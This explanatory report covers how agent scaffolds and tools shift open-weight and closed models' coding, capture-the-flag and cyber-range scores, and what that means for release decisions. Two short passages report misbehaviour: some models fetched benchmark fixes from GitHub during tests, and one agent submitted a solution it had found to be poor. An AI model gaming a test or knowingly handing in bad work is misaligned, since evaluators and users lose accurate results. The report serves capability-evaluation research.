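# How agent scaffolds and tools raise the coding and cyber performance of open-weight models

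## What an agent scaffold is and how its effect is measured

An agent scaffold is a program that connects a language model to tools, such as a command line or a file editor, and calls the model repeatedly until a task ends. A language model alone only produces text, so it can propose a repair to a program but cannot open the program's files or run its tests. A scaffold adds those abilities without changing the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode are scaffolds. Many sources call a scaffold a "harness" or "agent framework".

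Scaffolds matter especially for open-weight models because anyone can build a new one around a downloaded model long after its release. Researchers therefore want to know how close these models come to the best commercial agents with good tools, and how much capability a developer misses by testing a model without them.

### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen models. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, keeps the weights private and offers access through its own service. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all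 to releases that include the training data and code. Most models called "open source" are below the top level because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code.

A scaffold can be open or closed regardless of whether the model it runs is. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the closed Claude Opus 5.5 inside OpenCode, and ran Qwen3.8-27B, on their own machines, inside Claude Code. Closed models can therefore also use a better open-source scaffold, which complicates any claim that it helps open-weight models catch up.

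### The loop, step by step

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a set of security tasks for AI agents, write the loop as three operations that repeat at every step *t*:

1. **Act.** The model reads the memory *m*ₜ, which begins as the task description, and produces a response containing an action *a*ₜ, for instance a shell command.
2. **Execute.** The scaffold runs *a*ₜ in the test environment, changing the environment's state from *s*ₜ₋₁ to *s*ₜ, and collects the output *o*ₜ.
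3. **Update.** The scaffold adds the response and the output to the memory, which becomes *m*ₜ₊₁.

The cycle stops when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, produced its *SWE-bench Verified* results with a scaffold that shows the model its remaining budget after each turn. If the model exceeds that budget, the scaffold submits the files as they are.

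In an invented example, a user of a small time-keeping library reports that the text "1h30" comes out as 60 minutes instead of 90. The scaffold sends the model this report, a list of tools and a budget. The model replies with a search for the word "duration", and the scaffold runs the search and returns eleven matches in four files. The model opens the most likely file, reads the parsing function, and writes a short script that reproduces the error. It then edits the function so that a bare number after the hours counts as minutes, and the script prints 90. The model next runs the library's existing tests, and one fails because the function now accepts the malformed text "1h-30", which it used to reject. The model tightens the rule, reruns the tests without a failure, and submits the fix.

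A model limited to a single written answer would probably have stopped at the first edit. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models in roughly this way. A search program picked files by their word overlap with the issue, and the model wrote one patch (a list of line changes) without being able to run anything. Claude 2, the best model in the original test, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Retrieval was part of the problem. In almost half of the cases, the search returned none of the files that the human fix had changed, even with room for 27,000 tokens of code. But even when given exactly the right files, Claude 2 resolved only 4.8% of the issues. When it relied on the search, fewer than half of its patches could be applied to the code, an error that an agent with a command line would have discovered at once.

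A scaffold also manages what stays in the model's input. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, list this as one of a scaffold's three jobs, along with providing tools and deciding when to stop. Managing the input can matter a good deal when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave one model a window of 20,480 tokens and compared two configurations of the same harness. One kept the whole conversation, while the other shortened old tool results and reacted to stalled or repeated work. The second configuration completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for the first.

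### Software issues, flags and simulated networks

Most of the coding evidence comes from SWE-bench. Jimenez and colleagues built its 2,294 tasks from real issues in twelve popular Python projects, each with the fix that the project's maintainers had accepted. The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Its attempt is then scored on two groups of tests that it cannot see. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. Tests in the second group passed both before and after, so they check that nothing else broke. In the invented example, a test for "1h30" would belong to the first group and a test for "1h-30" to the second. An attempt resolves an issue only if it passes both groups, and the resolve rate is the share of issues resolved.

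Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because their tests required details that the issue never mentioned, such as the exact wording of a warning. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers per task. A serious objection from any one of them was enough to exclude a task, and about 68% were excluded. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder, and most are small. The annotators judged that 196 would take a developer under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks are still flawed, and they see a high risk that models were trained on the fixes.

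Two scores on "SWE-bench" may refer to different sets of tasks. Besides Verified, the SWE-bench site lists Lite, a 300-task subset that costs less to run, and Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Even on Verified, Epoch AI uses only the 484 tasks that run reliably on its machines. The main leaderboard also mixes systems with different scaffolds, so the maintainers of SWE-bench keep a separate "bash only" ranking in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal loop with only a shell. Network access can also affect scores. When Liu and Han left it on in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the real fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs.

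A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security exercise in which the agent must find a secret string, the flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. Finding the flag proves that the agent solved the task, so a program can score it as 1 or 0. Zhang and colleagues took 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions and measured the difficulty of each by the fastest human team's time, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Because all-or-nothing scoring hides partial progress, they also split each task into a sequence of questions and report the fraction that the agent answers correctly. This fraction is not comparable with the all-or-nothing score because the questions guide the agent.

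AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that even hard CTF tasks test skills one at a time. A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine those skills in a simulated network where each stage of an attack opens the way to the next. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. The main score in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is the average number of steps completed over ten runs, plotted against the number of tokens used. AISI also counts complete runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished this range in 3 of 10 attempts. A model can average 16 steps without ever finishing the range. If a model stalls at step 11, the cause is unclear from the score alone. The model may lack the security skill for step 12, or it may have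 lost track of a long task. A better scaffold could plausibly fix the second problem but not the first. The ranges in that study had no active defenders, so a high score does not establish that a model could succeed against a well-guarded network.

### Attempts, budgets and elicitation

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when nothing has changed. The usual score is pass@1, the chance of success in one attempt, averaged over the tasks. Testers often average the results of several attempts to get a steadier estimate of it. A more lenient score, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of *k* attempts succeeds.

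The token budget limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. Budgets look very large because most scaffolds resend the whole history to the model at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call reads 100,000, and all hundred calls read about 5 million in total. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new text per attempt and 20 million of repeated text that the provider has stored. AISI allowed 2.5 million per attempt on its shorter security tasks and 100 million per run on the range. An attempt that runs out of tokens is usually scored as a failure, so a comparison under a small budget partly measures how efficiently each agent uses tokens.

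Elicitation is the search for the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists scaffolds among its techniques and warns that testers who do too little elicitation may badly underestimate a model. Brand and Denain measured a score of 33% on SWE-bench Verified for DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 with their tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffold called Agentless. In Brand and Denain's runs, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, and each such failure made the attempt fail. They suspect that developers tune models to some scaffolds more than others. Neither number is R1-0528's definitive score because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, a test of an agent measures the model and the harness together.

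### Scaffold gain and change in the gap

Two quantities often get mixed up in this literature. The scaffold gain belongs to one model:

gain = score with the scaffold − score without it

The change in the gap involves two models, one closed and one open-weight:

change in gap = (closed − open, with the scaffold) − (closed − open, without it)

Rearranging the four scores shows that the change in the gap equals the closed model's gain minus the open model's gain. An open-weight model catches up, in percentage points, only if the scaffold helps it *more* than it helps the closed model. A large gain for the open model is not enough. The scores in this table are invented:

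| Case | Open model, without → with | Closed model, without → with | Gains (open, closed) | Gap, without → with | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 10% → 40% | 20% → 50% | 30, 30 | 10 → 10 | 0 |
| Closed model gains more | 10% → 30% | 20% → 60% | 20, 40 | 10 → 30 | +20 |
| Open model gains more | 10% → 45% | 20% → 50% | 35, 30 | 10 → 5 | −5 |

In the middle row, both models triple their scores, so the gap between them triples too. Results for the open model alone would show the large gain but not the wider gap. Near the top of a test, the gap can mislead in the other direction. A closed model that already solves 95% of the tasks can gain at most 5 points, so the gap shrinks there no matter how the scaffold affects performance on harder tasks.

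The measured gap between two models depends on the scaffold they run in. On Liu and Han's larger set of SWE-bench Verified tasks, Qwen3.8-27B passed 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93.1%, a gap of about 14 points. In OpenCode, they passed 70.1% and 93.4%, a gap of about 23 points. (The Claude figures cover 391 of the 445 tasks, so the gaps are approximate.) Qwen's lower score in OpenCode was associated with responses that hit the output length limit, which OpenCode did not continue. On a smaller set of hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

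That comparison is between two scaffolds, as in most recent experiments. "Without a scaffold" can mean a single written answer, as in the first SWE-bench tests, or a simpler agent loop. The two baselines give very different gains, so readers need to know which one a study used.

Noise also makes the effect hard to measure. On 500 tasks, a model that passes half of them has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error rises to about 3.2 points for a gain, which is the difference between two such scores, and to about 4.5 points for a change in the gap between two models, which combines four. Running every configuration on the same tasks usually reduces these errors. But on 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han found that changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. They calculated that a test of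 that size detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

### Why later scaffolds matter for release

Nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misuse, but copies remain on private machines. If the developer of a closed model learns that a new scaffold makes it much better at attacking networks, they can add monitoring, restrict accounts or withdraw the model. An open-weight developer who makes the same discovery cannot act on the copies already in circulation, so the decision to release a model has to account for scaffolds that do not exist yet.

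In OpenAI's example, GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval-based scaffold to 28.3% with CodeR. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same gain as such improvements. For most of the techniques surveyed, it was more than five times as much. The gain from an agent scaffold for short programming problems was equivalent to using more than ten times the training compute, though the scaffold made each use of the model about 80 times as expensive. The paper suggests that developers leave a "safety buffer" for later enhancements by applying protective measures at a capability level somewhat below the one they consider dangerous.

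It is much less clear how large the buffer should be. Those estimates came from other researchers' published results on models that are now several years old. Liu and Han's findings suggest that a developer who already tests in one mature scaffold may gain little from switching to another, since most of the differences they could bound on the larger task set were within 5 points. The findings do not cover models that developers tested only with single written answers, or future scaffolds that work in new ways.

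A developer who wants to know whether a model could carry out a dangerous task at all needs its score in the best available scaffold. The gain from that scaffold is the amount by which a test without one would understate the score. The gap between open and closed models is relevant to what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A scaffold that lifts open and closed models equally leaves the gap unchanged, but it still gives a more capable system to people whom no developer can monitor.

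## Coding experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Researchers measure a scaffold's contribution by running one model on the same tasks in two scaffolds. In coding, one early scaffold multiplied a model's score by almost seven, while several experiments from 2026 changed scores by only a point or two. The early experiments also provide little evidence about open-weight models, because few of those models could run as agents at the time.

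### From retrieval to a purpose-built interface

In the original SWE-bench test, a search program chose the files and the model wrote a single patch. Meta's CodeLlama models were the only open-weight models that could take in enough code, but they mostly returned placeholder text or unrelated code. To include an open-weight model in the comparison, Jimenez and colleagues trained two versions of CodeLlama, SWE-Llama 7b and 13b, on about 10,000 issues and human fixes from other Python projects. Each resolved 0.70% of the issues, while Claude 2 resolved 1.96%. More than half of the SWE-Llama patches applied cleanly to the code, compared with 43% of Claude 2's, so the patch format doesn't explain their lower score.

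Finding the right files mattered more. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied the files that the human fix had changed, SWE-Llama 13b resolved 91 of the 2,294 issues (4.0%) and Claude 2 resolved 110 (4.8%). Perfect retrieval added 3.3 points for the open model and 2.8 for the closed one. That difference could easily be chance, but a plausible cause is that SWE-Llama's training examples had also paired each issue with the relevant files. Without the supplied files, raising the limit on retrieved code from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens lowered Claude 2's score to 1.22% and both SWE-Llama models' scores to zero.

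In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) replaced the search program with an agent loop. They argued that an ordinary Linux shell suits language models poorly because changing a few lines in a file takes an awkward command, and the shell often prints nothing when the change goes wrong. SWE-agent keeps the shell but adds a few commands designed for a model. A file viewer shows up to 100 numbered lines, with a count of the lines above and below. An edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the result. If a syntax checker finds a serious error in the new text, such as wrong indentation, the scaffold discards the edit and shows the model the error. Search commands return up to 50 matches, and beyond that they return a message to narrow the query. SWE-agent also shortens all but the last five tool outputs to one line each.

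The table gives the scores on SWE-bench Lite.

| Setup | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and one patch | 2.67% | 4.33% |
| Shell only | 11.00% | not reported |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | 13.00% |

GPT-4 Turbo gained 15.3 points, 8.3 from a plain shell and 7 from the special commands. The average cost of a solved issue rose from $0.13 to $1.67. Claude 3 Opus did better than GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval but worse in SWE-agent, possibly because Yang and colleagues had developed the interface with GPT-4 Turbo.

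They then changed one part of the interface at a time and reran GPT-4 Turbo. Without the edit command, the score fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. It was 15.0% without the syntax check and 12.7% when the viewer showed whole files. A search tool that displayed matches one by one did worse (12.0%) than no search tool (15.7%), because the model tended to page through every match until it ran out of budget or room in its input. With 300 tasks, a score of 18% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The three-point effect of the syntax check is therefore uncertain, but the loss from removing the edit command is hard to explain by noise. The run records suggest why editing mattered. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance was only 57.2%.

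Yang and colleagues also tried open-weight models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, but called their performance as agents "subpar" and gave no scores. Llama 3's context window held only 8,000 tokens, which left little room for a long series of commands and results. SWE-agent therefore probably widened the gap between closed and open-weight models when it appeared. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the full SWE-bench rose from 1.31% to 12.47%, and an open-weight model would have needed to gain about 11 points to keep pace.

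### A fixed pipeline and a minimal loop

Other researchers doubted that the model should control the loop at all. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, argued that the models of the time often chose poor actions and that one wrong step could spoil all the later ones. Their program fixes the order of work in advance:

1. The model sees the names of the project's files and picks the suspicious ones. A similarity search over the code adds others.
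2. The model narrows these files down to particular functions and then to the places to edit.
3. It writes several candidate patches, along with tests meant to reproduce the bug.
4. The program runs those tests and the project's existing ones, ranks the patches and submits the best.

Agentless resolved 32% of SWE-bench Lite issues, the highest score of any open-source system at the time, at $0.70 per issue. SWE-agent scored 18% with a different model, so comparing the two scores does not isolate the scaffold's effect. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists GPT-4o at 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless. This comparison still changes both the scaffold and the number of candidate patches, since Agentless chooses among several and SWE-agent submits one.

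In July 2025, the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold with even less structure. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is a shell. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 7 points lower with only a shell than with SWE-agent. According to SWE-bench, mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified at release, and the SWE-agent project later put its score above 74%. The survey lists scores with Claude Opus 4.5 of 76.8% for mini-SWE-agent and 77.6% for OpenHands, a much larger open-source scaffold.

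This is probably because, by 2025, developers were training models specifically for agentic coding. A model that can already write a careful shell edit, check the file afterwards and limit its own search results gains little from commands that do this for it. If so, weaker models should still struggle with a bare shell, and some do. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) measured 29.0% for the open-weight Qwen3-32B in OpenHands and 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent.

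*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) brings back specialised tools but has the model write them. It starts from mini-SWE-agent and changes little more than the prompts. The model is told at the start that it may write scripts to use as tools, and after every command a message prompts it to consider whether a new tool would help. One such script edits files and prints a warning if the text to be replaced is missing, much like the feedback SWE-agent's designers built by hand. Another displays library catalogue records in readable form, which helped with a bug in software that processes them. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5's score rose from 65.0% to 68.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 70.6% to 75.4%.

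GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model, fell from 44% to 14% on a subset of 50 tasks. It failed to use the tools as intended and often got stuck in a loop. Scores on so few tasks are unreliable (Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 14 points on the subset but under 5 on the full set), but a loss of 15 tasks out of 50 is too large to dismiss. The experiment included no open-weight models, but a scaffold that helps the best models may also hurt the small open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

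### Published scores that an open scaffold did not reproduce

Mistral's open-weight model Devstral Small 2 has a published score of 68.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but it scores 56.4% in mini-SWE-agent on the public leaderboard. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) compares this with a much larger gap for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI published a score of 62.4% for that model, but its leaderboard score is 26%.

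Mavrin traced much of the gpt-oss problem to tools that the scaffold lacked. In the leaderboard logs, gpt-oss-120b called a tool named "apply_patch" 860 times, although its instructions didn't mention one. The model had evidently learned in training to edit files with that tool. Mavrin then gave the smaller gpt-oss-20b prompts without any tool definitions and found that it tried to call others, including tools for listing folders, searching code and opening files.

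The message format was another mismatch. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models on a format called Harmony, but most software for running models converts between Harmony and a more common format. Mavrin built a scaffold on top of mini-SWE-agent that uses Harmony directly and supplies the tools that the model expects. The model called these tools reliably only when their definitions were in the system message, which contains the opening instructions of a session. In the new scaffold, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% with high reasoning effort and 53.3% with medium effort, compared with OpenAI's published scores of 60.7% and 53.2%.

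Two such close matches make it hard to argue that OpenAI's scores for the smaller model were inflated. The final test changed both the tools and the format, so the matches do not show how much each contributed to the recovery. Mavrin also restarted high-effort attempts that had overflowed the model's input limit, which a strict single-attempt test would not allow. The logs show a likely cause of the 36-point discrepancy for gpt-oss-120b, but there is no corrected run to confirm it. The 11.6-point difference for Devstral has no diagnosed cause.

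If OpenAI's figure is right, the leaderboard score badly understates gpt-oss-120b's ability, even though the model was tested with a scaffold that included a working shell and a sensible loop. For an open-weight model, part of elicitation is finding out which tools and formats its developer used in training, and developers do not always publish them.

### Recent open models in several scaffolds

The choice of scaffold often matters much less when the scaffold and model work together properly. The largest of these experiments, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), tested three open-weight models with three scaffolds on 642 repaired tasks, which are longer and more varied than those of SWE-bench Verified. Two of the scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, have separate tools for reading, searching and editing. The third, mini-SWE-agent, has only a shell and stops any command after 30 seconds.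 In the table, the number in brackets is how many of the 51 hardest tasks the model solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had little room to improve on the full set. GLM-5.3's results also barely changed between scaffolds on the hard tasks, where it had more room. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, solved 41% of the hard tasks in Pi and 63% in OpenCode, a larger gap than on the full set. Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variation in success to the scaffold, 2.7% to the model and 32% to the task. These shares come from three capable models in three working scaffolds, and they would be different if one of the nine pairings had failed as gpt-oss did.

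The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. Vats and Golev found far larger differences on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The open-weight MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% of them in a scaffold called Goose and 46% in both OpenCode and OpenHands, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of that gap may exist because the scaffolds count tokens differently.

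On tasks that involved tuning software to run faster, the choice of model again affected results much more than the choice of scaffold. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) tested GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen models on 65 of these tasks in OpenHands, OpenCode and Claude Code. The GLM model beat the DeepSeek model by 12.7 points on average. OpenHands led the other two scaffolds by just over 3 points, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the best scaffold differed between models.

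Results on SWE-bench Verified have varied more. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking and up to 11% for GPT-5. These are the largest differences Epoch AI saw, so typical ones are presumably smaller.

### Claude Code and Codex against plainer loops

If careful scaffold engineering added much capability, AI companies' own coding agents should outperform other scaffolds running the same models. METR, a research group that tests AI agents on long tasks, checked this in February 2026. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and reads the result. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a scaffold that generates several possible actions at each step, has copies of the model rate them, and carries out the highest-rated one. METR compared time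 horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time.

Neither commercial agent did significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of METR's random resamples of the data. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but not conclusively. When METR raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million, the preliminary result barely changed.

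Some reasons appear in the transcripts. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Both products are designed for a person to check in and redirect the agent, but nobody does this in METR's tasks. METR also suggests that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for coding, might benefit more from Codex than GPT-5 did.

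METR's result is compatible with Mavrin's. METR compared scaffolds that all worked, and it inspected runs where a commercial agent did unusually badly to rule out technical faults, whereas the leaderboard run of gpt-oss-120b contained such a fault. A tester's standard scaffold can still limit scores, however. When Epoch AI substantially upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in the same month, the scores of the models it retested rose significantly.

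### Task type, model strength and training

Some large differences arise because the scaffold does not suit the task. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), agents solve electrical engineering problems and write down the answers. Every model did worse in Aider, a scaffold for editing code, than in OpenCode. Out of a maximum score of 1, the open-weight GLM-4.6 dropped from 0.78 in OpenCode to 0.44 in Aider, while the stronger Kimi K2.5 dropped only from 0.93 to 0.85. The choice of scaffold also affects closed models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold, and GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

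An agent loop can lower a model's score when the task is simple enough. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a test in which models fill in one missing method of a program. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open-weight model trained for use in SWE-agent, scored 66.6 when it received the surrounding file and wrote a single answer. It scored 39.6 when it ran as an agent and had to find that file itself within ten steps. With 75 steps it scored 63.5, so most of the loss came from the step limit.

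Model strength explains part of the remaining variation. GPT-5-Nano, Qwen3-32B and Inkling were all more sensitive to the scaffold than stronger models in the same or similar tests. But strength cannot explain all of it, because gpt-oss-120b is more capable than gpt-oss-20b and still did very badly in a scaffold that lacked its tools.

The gpt-oss failure points to an effect of training on one particular scaffold. Thangarajah and colleagues studied this effect directly. Much of the public training data for open coding agents consists of recorded runs in OpenHands. The researchers tested four models fine-tuned for coding, two of them on such data, along with the general models they were built from. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified.

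| Model | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 29.0% | 8.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 26.4% | 33.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 15.6% | 50.8% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 25.2% | 14.0% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 46.0% | 35.8% |

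SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode, less than half its base model's score, because it writes tool calls in a format that OpenCode cannot read. As a result, most of its attempts contained no usable action. Thangarajah and colleagues argue that fine-tuning also caused the other drops, because the fine-tuned models' scores vary by more points across scaffolds than the base models' scores do.

The table supports the weaker conclusion that fine-tuning apparently taught the models general coding skills, along with some habits that suit only certain scaffolds. Fine-tuning raised the score in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold. The base Qwen3-32B's score varies across scaffolds by a factor of 3.6, which is more in relative terms than the scores of three of the four fine-tuned models do. Some of the apparent drop may also reflect different test conditions, because most of the OpenHands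 scores come from other groups' reports, while Thangarajah and colleagues ran the remaining scaffolds themselves.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) tests those habits more cleanly. It trained a separate copy of one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in each of three scaffolds. Before training, the model scored 64.0% in OpenHands, 62.4% in Claude Code and 57.2% in OpenCode. The trained copies peaked at 70.4%, 68.2% and 66.6%, each in the scaffold it was trained in. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds shrank from 6.8 points to 3.8, and the model gained most in OpenCode, where it had been weakest. Peak scores somewhat overstate performance because they come from the best point in each training run. The paper also compares KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, another open-weight coding model, with an untuned Qwen model. KAT-Coder was 3.4 points ahead in Claude Code, the scaffold in which its developers report results,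 and 0.4 points behind in OpenHands.

### Whether open models gained more

The change in the gap can be calculated only for the few experiments that test both an open and a closed model in the same two scaffolds. In this table, a negative change means the gap narrowed. The last row uses Liu and Han's scores.

| Change of setup | Open model | Closed model | Change in gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
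| Retrieved files → correct files | SWE-Llama 13b, 0.7% → 4.0% | Claude 2, 2.0% → 4.8% | −0.4 |
| mini-SWE-agent → developer's own setup | Devstral Small 2, 56.4% → 68.0% | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8% → 80.9% | −7.5 |
| mini-SWE-agent → developer's own setup | gpt-oss-120b, 26.0% → 62.4% | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8% → 80.9% | −32.3 |
| mini-SWE-agent → OpenCode | Qwen3.8-27B, 79.3% → 70.1% | Claude Opus 5.5, 93.1% → 93.4% | +9.5 |

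The two large reductions were measured with each model in its own developer's setup, so the models being compared never ran in the same improved scaffold. The developers' scores may reflect better prompts or more computation as well as better tools. The 32-point reduction for gpt-oss-120b comes mostly from fixing a poor match between the model and its scaffold, and the model still trails Claude Opus 4.5 by 18.5 points.

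Of the experiments here, only Liu and Han's moved both open and closed models between the same two agent scaffolds, and the gap between the models grew. An open-source scaffold with more features can therefore leave an open model further behind if it handles that model's output badly, as OpenCode did with Qwen's longest responses.

These cases suggest that open-weight models lose more performance than closed ones under an unsuitable scaffold, and so gain more from switching to a suitable one. They do not show that better scaffolds generally favour open models. Three of the four rows also rely on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped recommending in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because its tasks had increasingly leaked into training data. A model that has memorised a fix depends less on its tools, so the scaffold could matter more on unfamiliar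 code than these scores suggest.

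## Experiments with web browsing and retrieval switched on and off

Web search and related tools have added 12 to 21 points to the scores of the open-weight Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on hard factual questions. There is much less evidence that browsing helps with software or security tasks. Search also makes scores harder to interpret, because the answers to many tests are online.

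### How a browsing agent works

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes browsing as two operations. A search sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of links with short extracts. A visit opens one of the pages and extracts the parts relevant to the task. The model reads the result, notes what it has learned, and decides whether to search again, open another page or answer.

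Suppose a programmer asks an agent which version of a library dropped support for a date format. The agent's first search finds release notes that mention the change but give the number of a discussion thread instead of the version. The agent then searches for that number, which it didn't have until it read the notes, and finds the version in the thread. One-shot retrieval from a fixed collection, as in the first SWE-bench tests, doesn't allow a second search, so the model never sees a document that the first one missed.

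A long search can fill the model's context window. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports tests in which the agent could take up to 300 steps on search tasks. When its input exceeded 256,000 tokens, the scaffold hid all earlier tool outputs.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains thousands of expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. Moonshot AI publishes its models' scores with and without tools. For most of these models, the tools are search, a web browser and a code interpreter. The figures in the table come from the K2 Thinking announcement, Moonshot AI's model card for that model, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* and *Kimi K3*. The first three rows cover only the text questions, and the others cover the full set.

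| Model | Weights | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 0905 | open | 7.9% | 21.7% | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | open | 23.9% | 44.9% | 21.0 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 24.8% | 35.2% | 10.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 30.1% | 50.2% | 20.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 34.7% | 54.0% | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 |
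| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 40.0% | 53.0% | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 43.5% | 56.0% | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 44.5% | 58.0% | 13.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | closed | 53.3% | 63.0% | 9.7 |

Kimi K2.6 trailed GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 5 to 10 points without tools, but led all three by 1 to 3 points with them. The pattern is weaker for Kimi K3. Tools narrowed its gap to Claude Fable 5 from 9.8 points to 7.0, but widened its gap to GPT-5.6 Sol from 1.0 to 2.0.

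In these comparisons, as in the Devstral and gpt-oss comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, many of the closed models' scores come from their own developers' setups, which weakens the comparison. Artificial Analysis (2025), an outside tester, measured 22.3% for Kimi K2 Thinking without tools, close to Moonshot's 23.9%. That supports Moonshot's no-tools score but not the gain from adding tools, which also includes whatever the code interpreter contributed.

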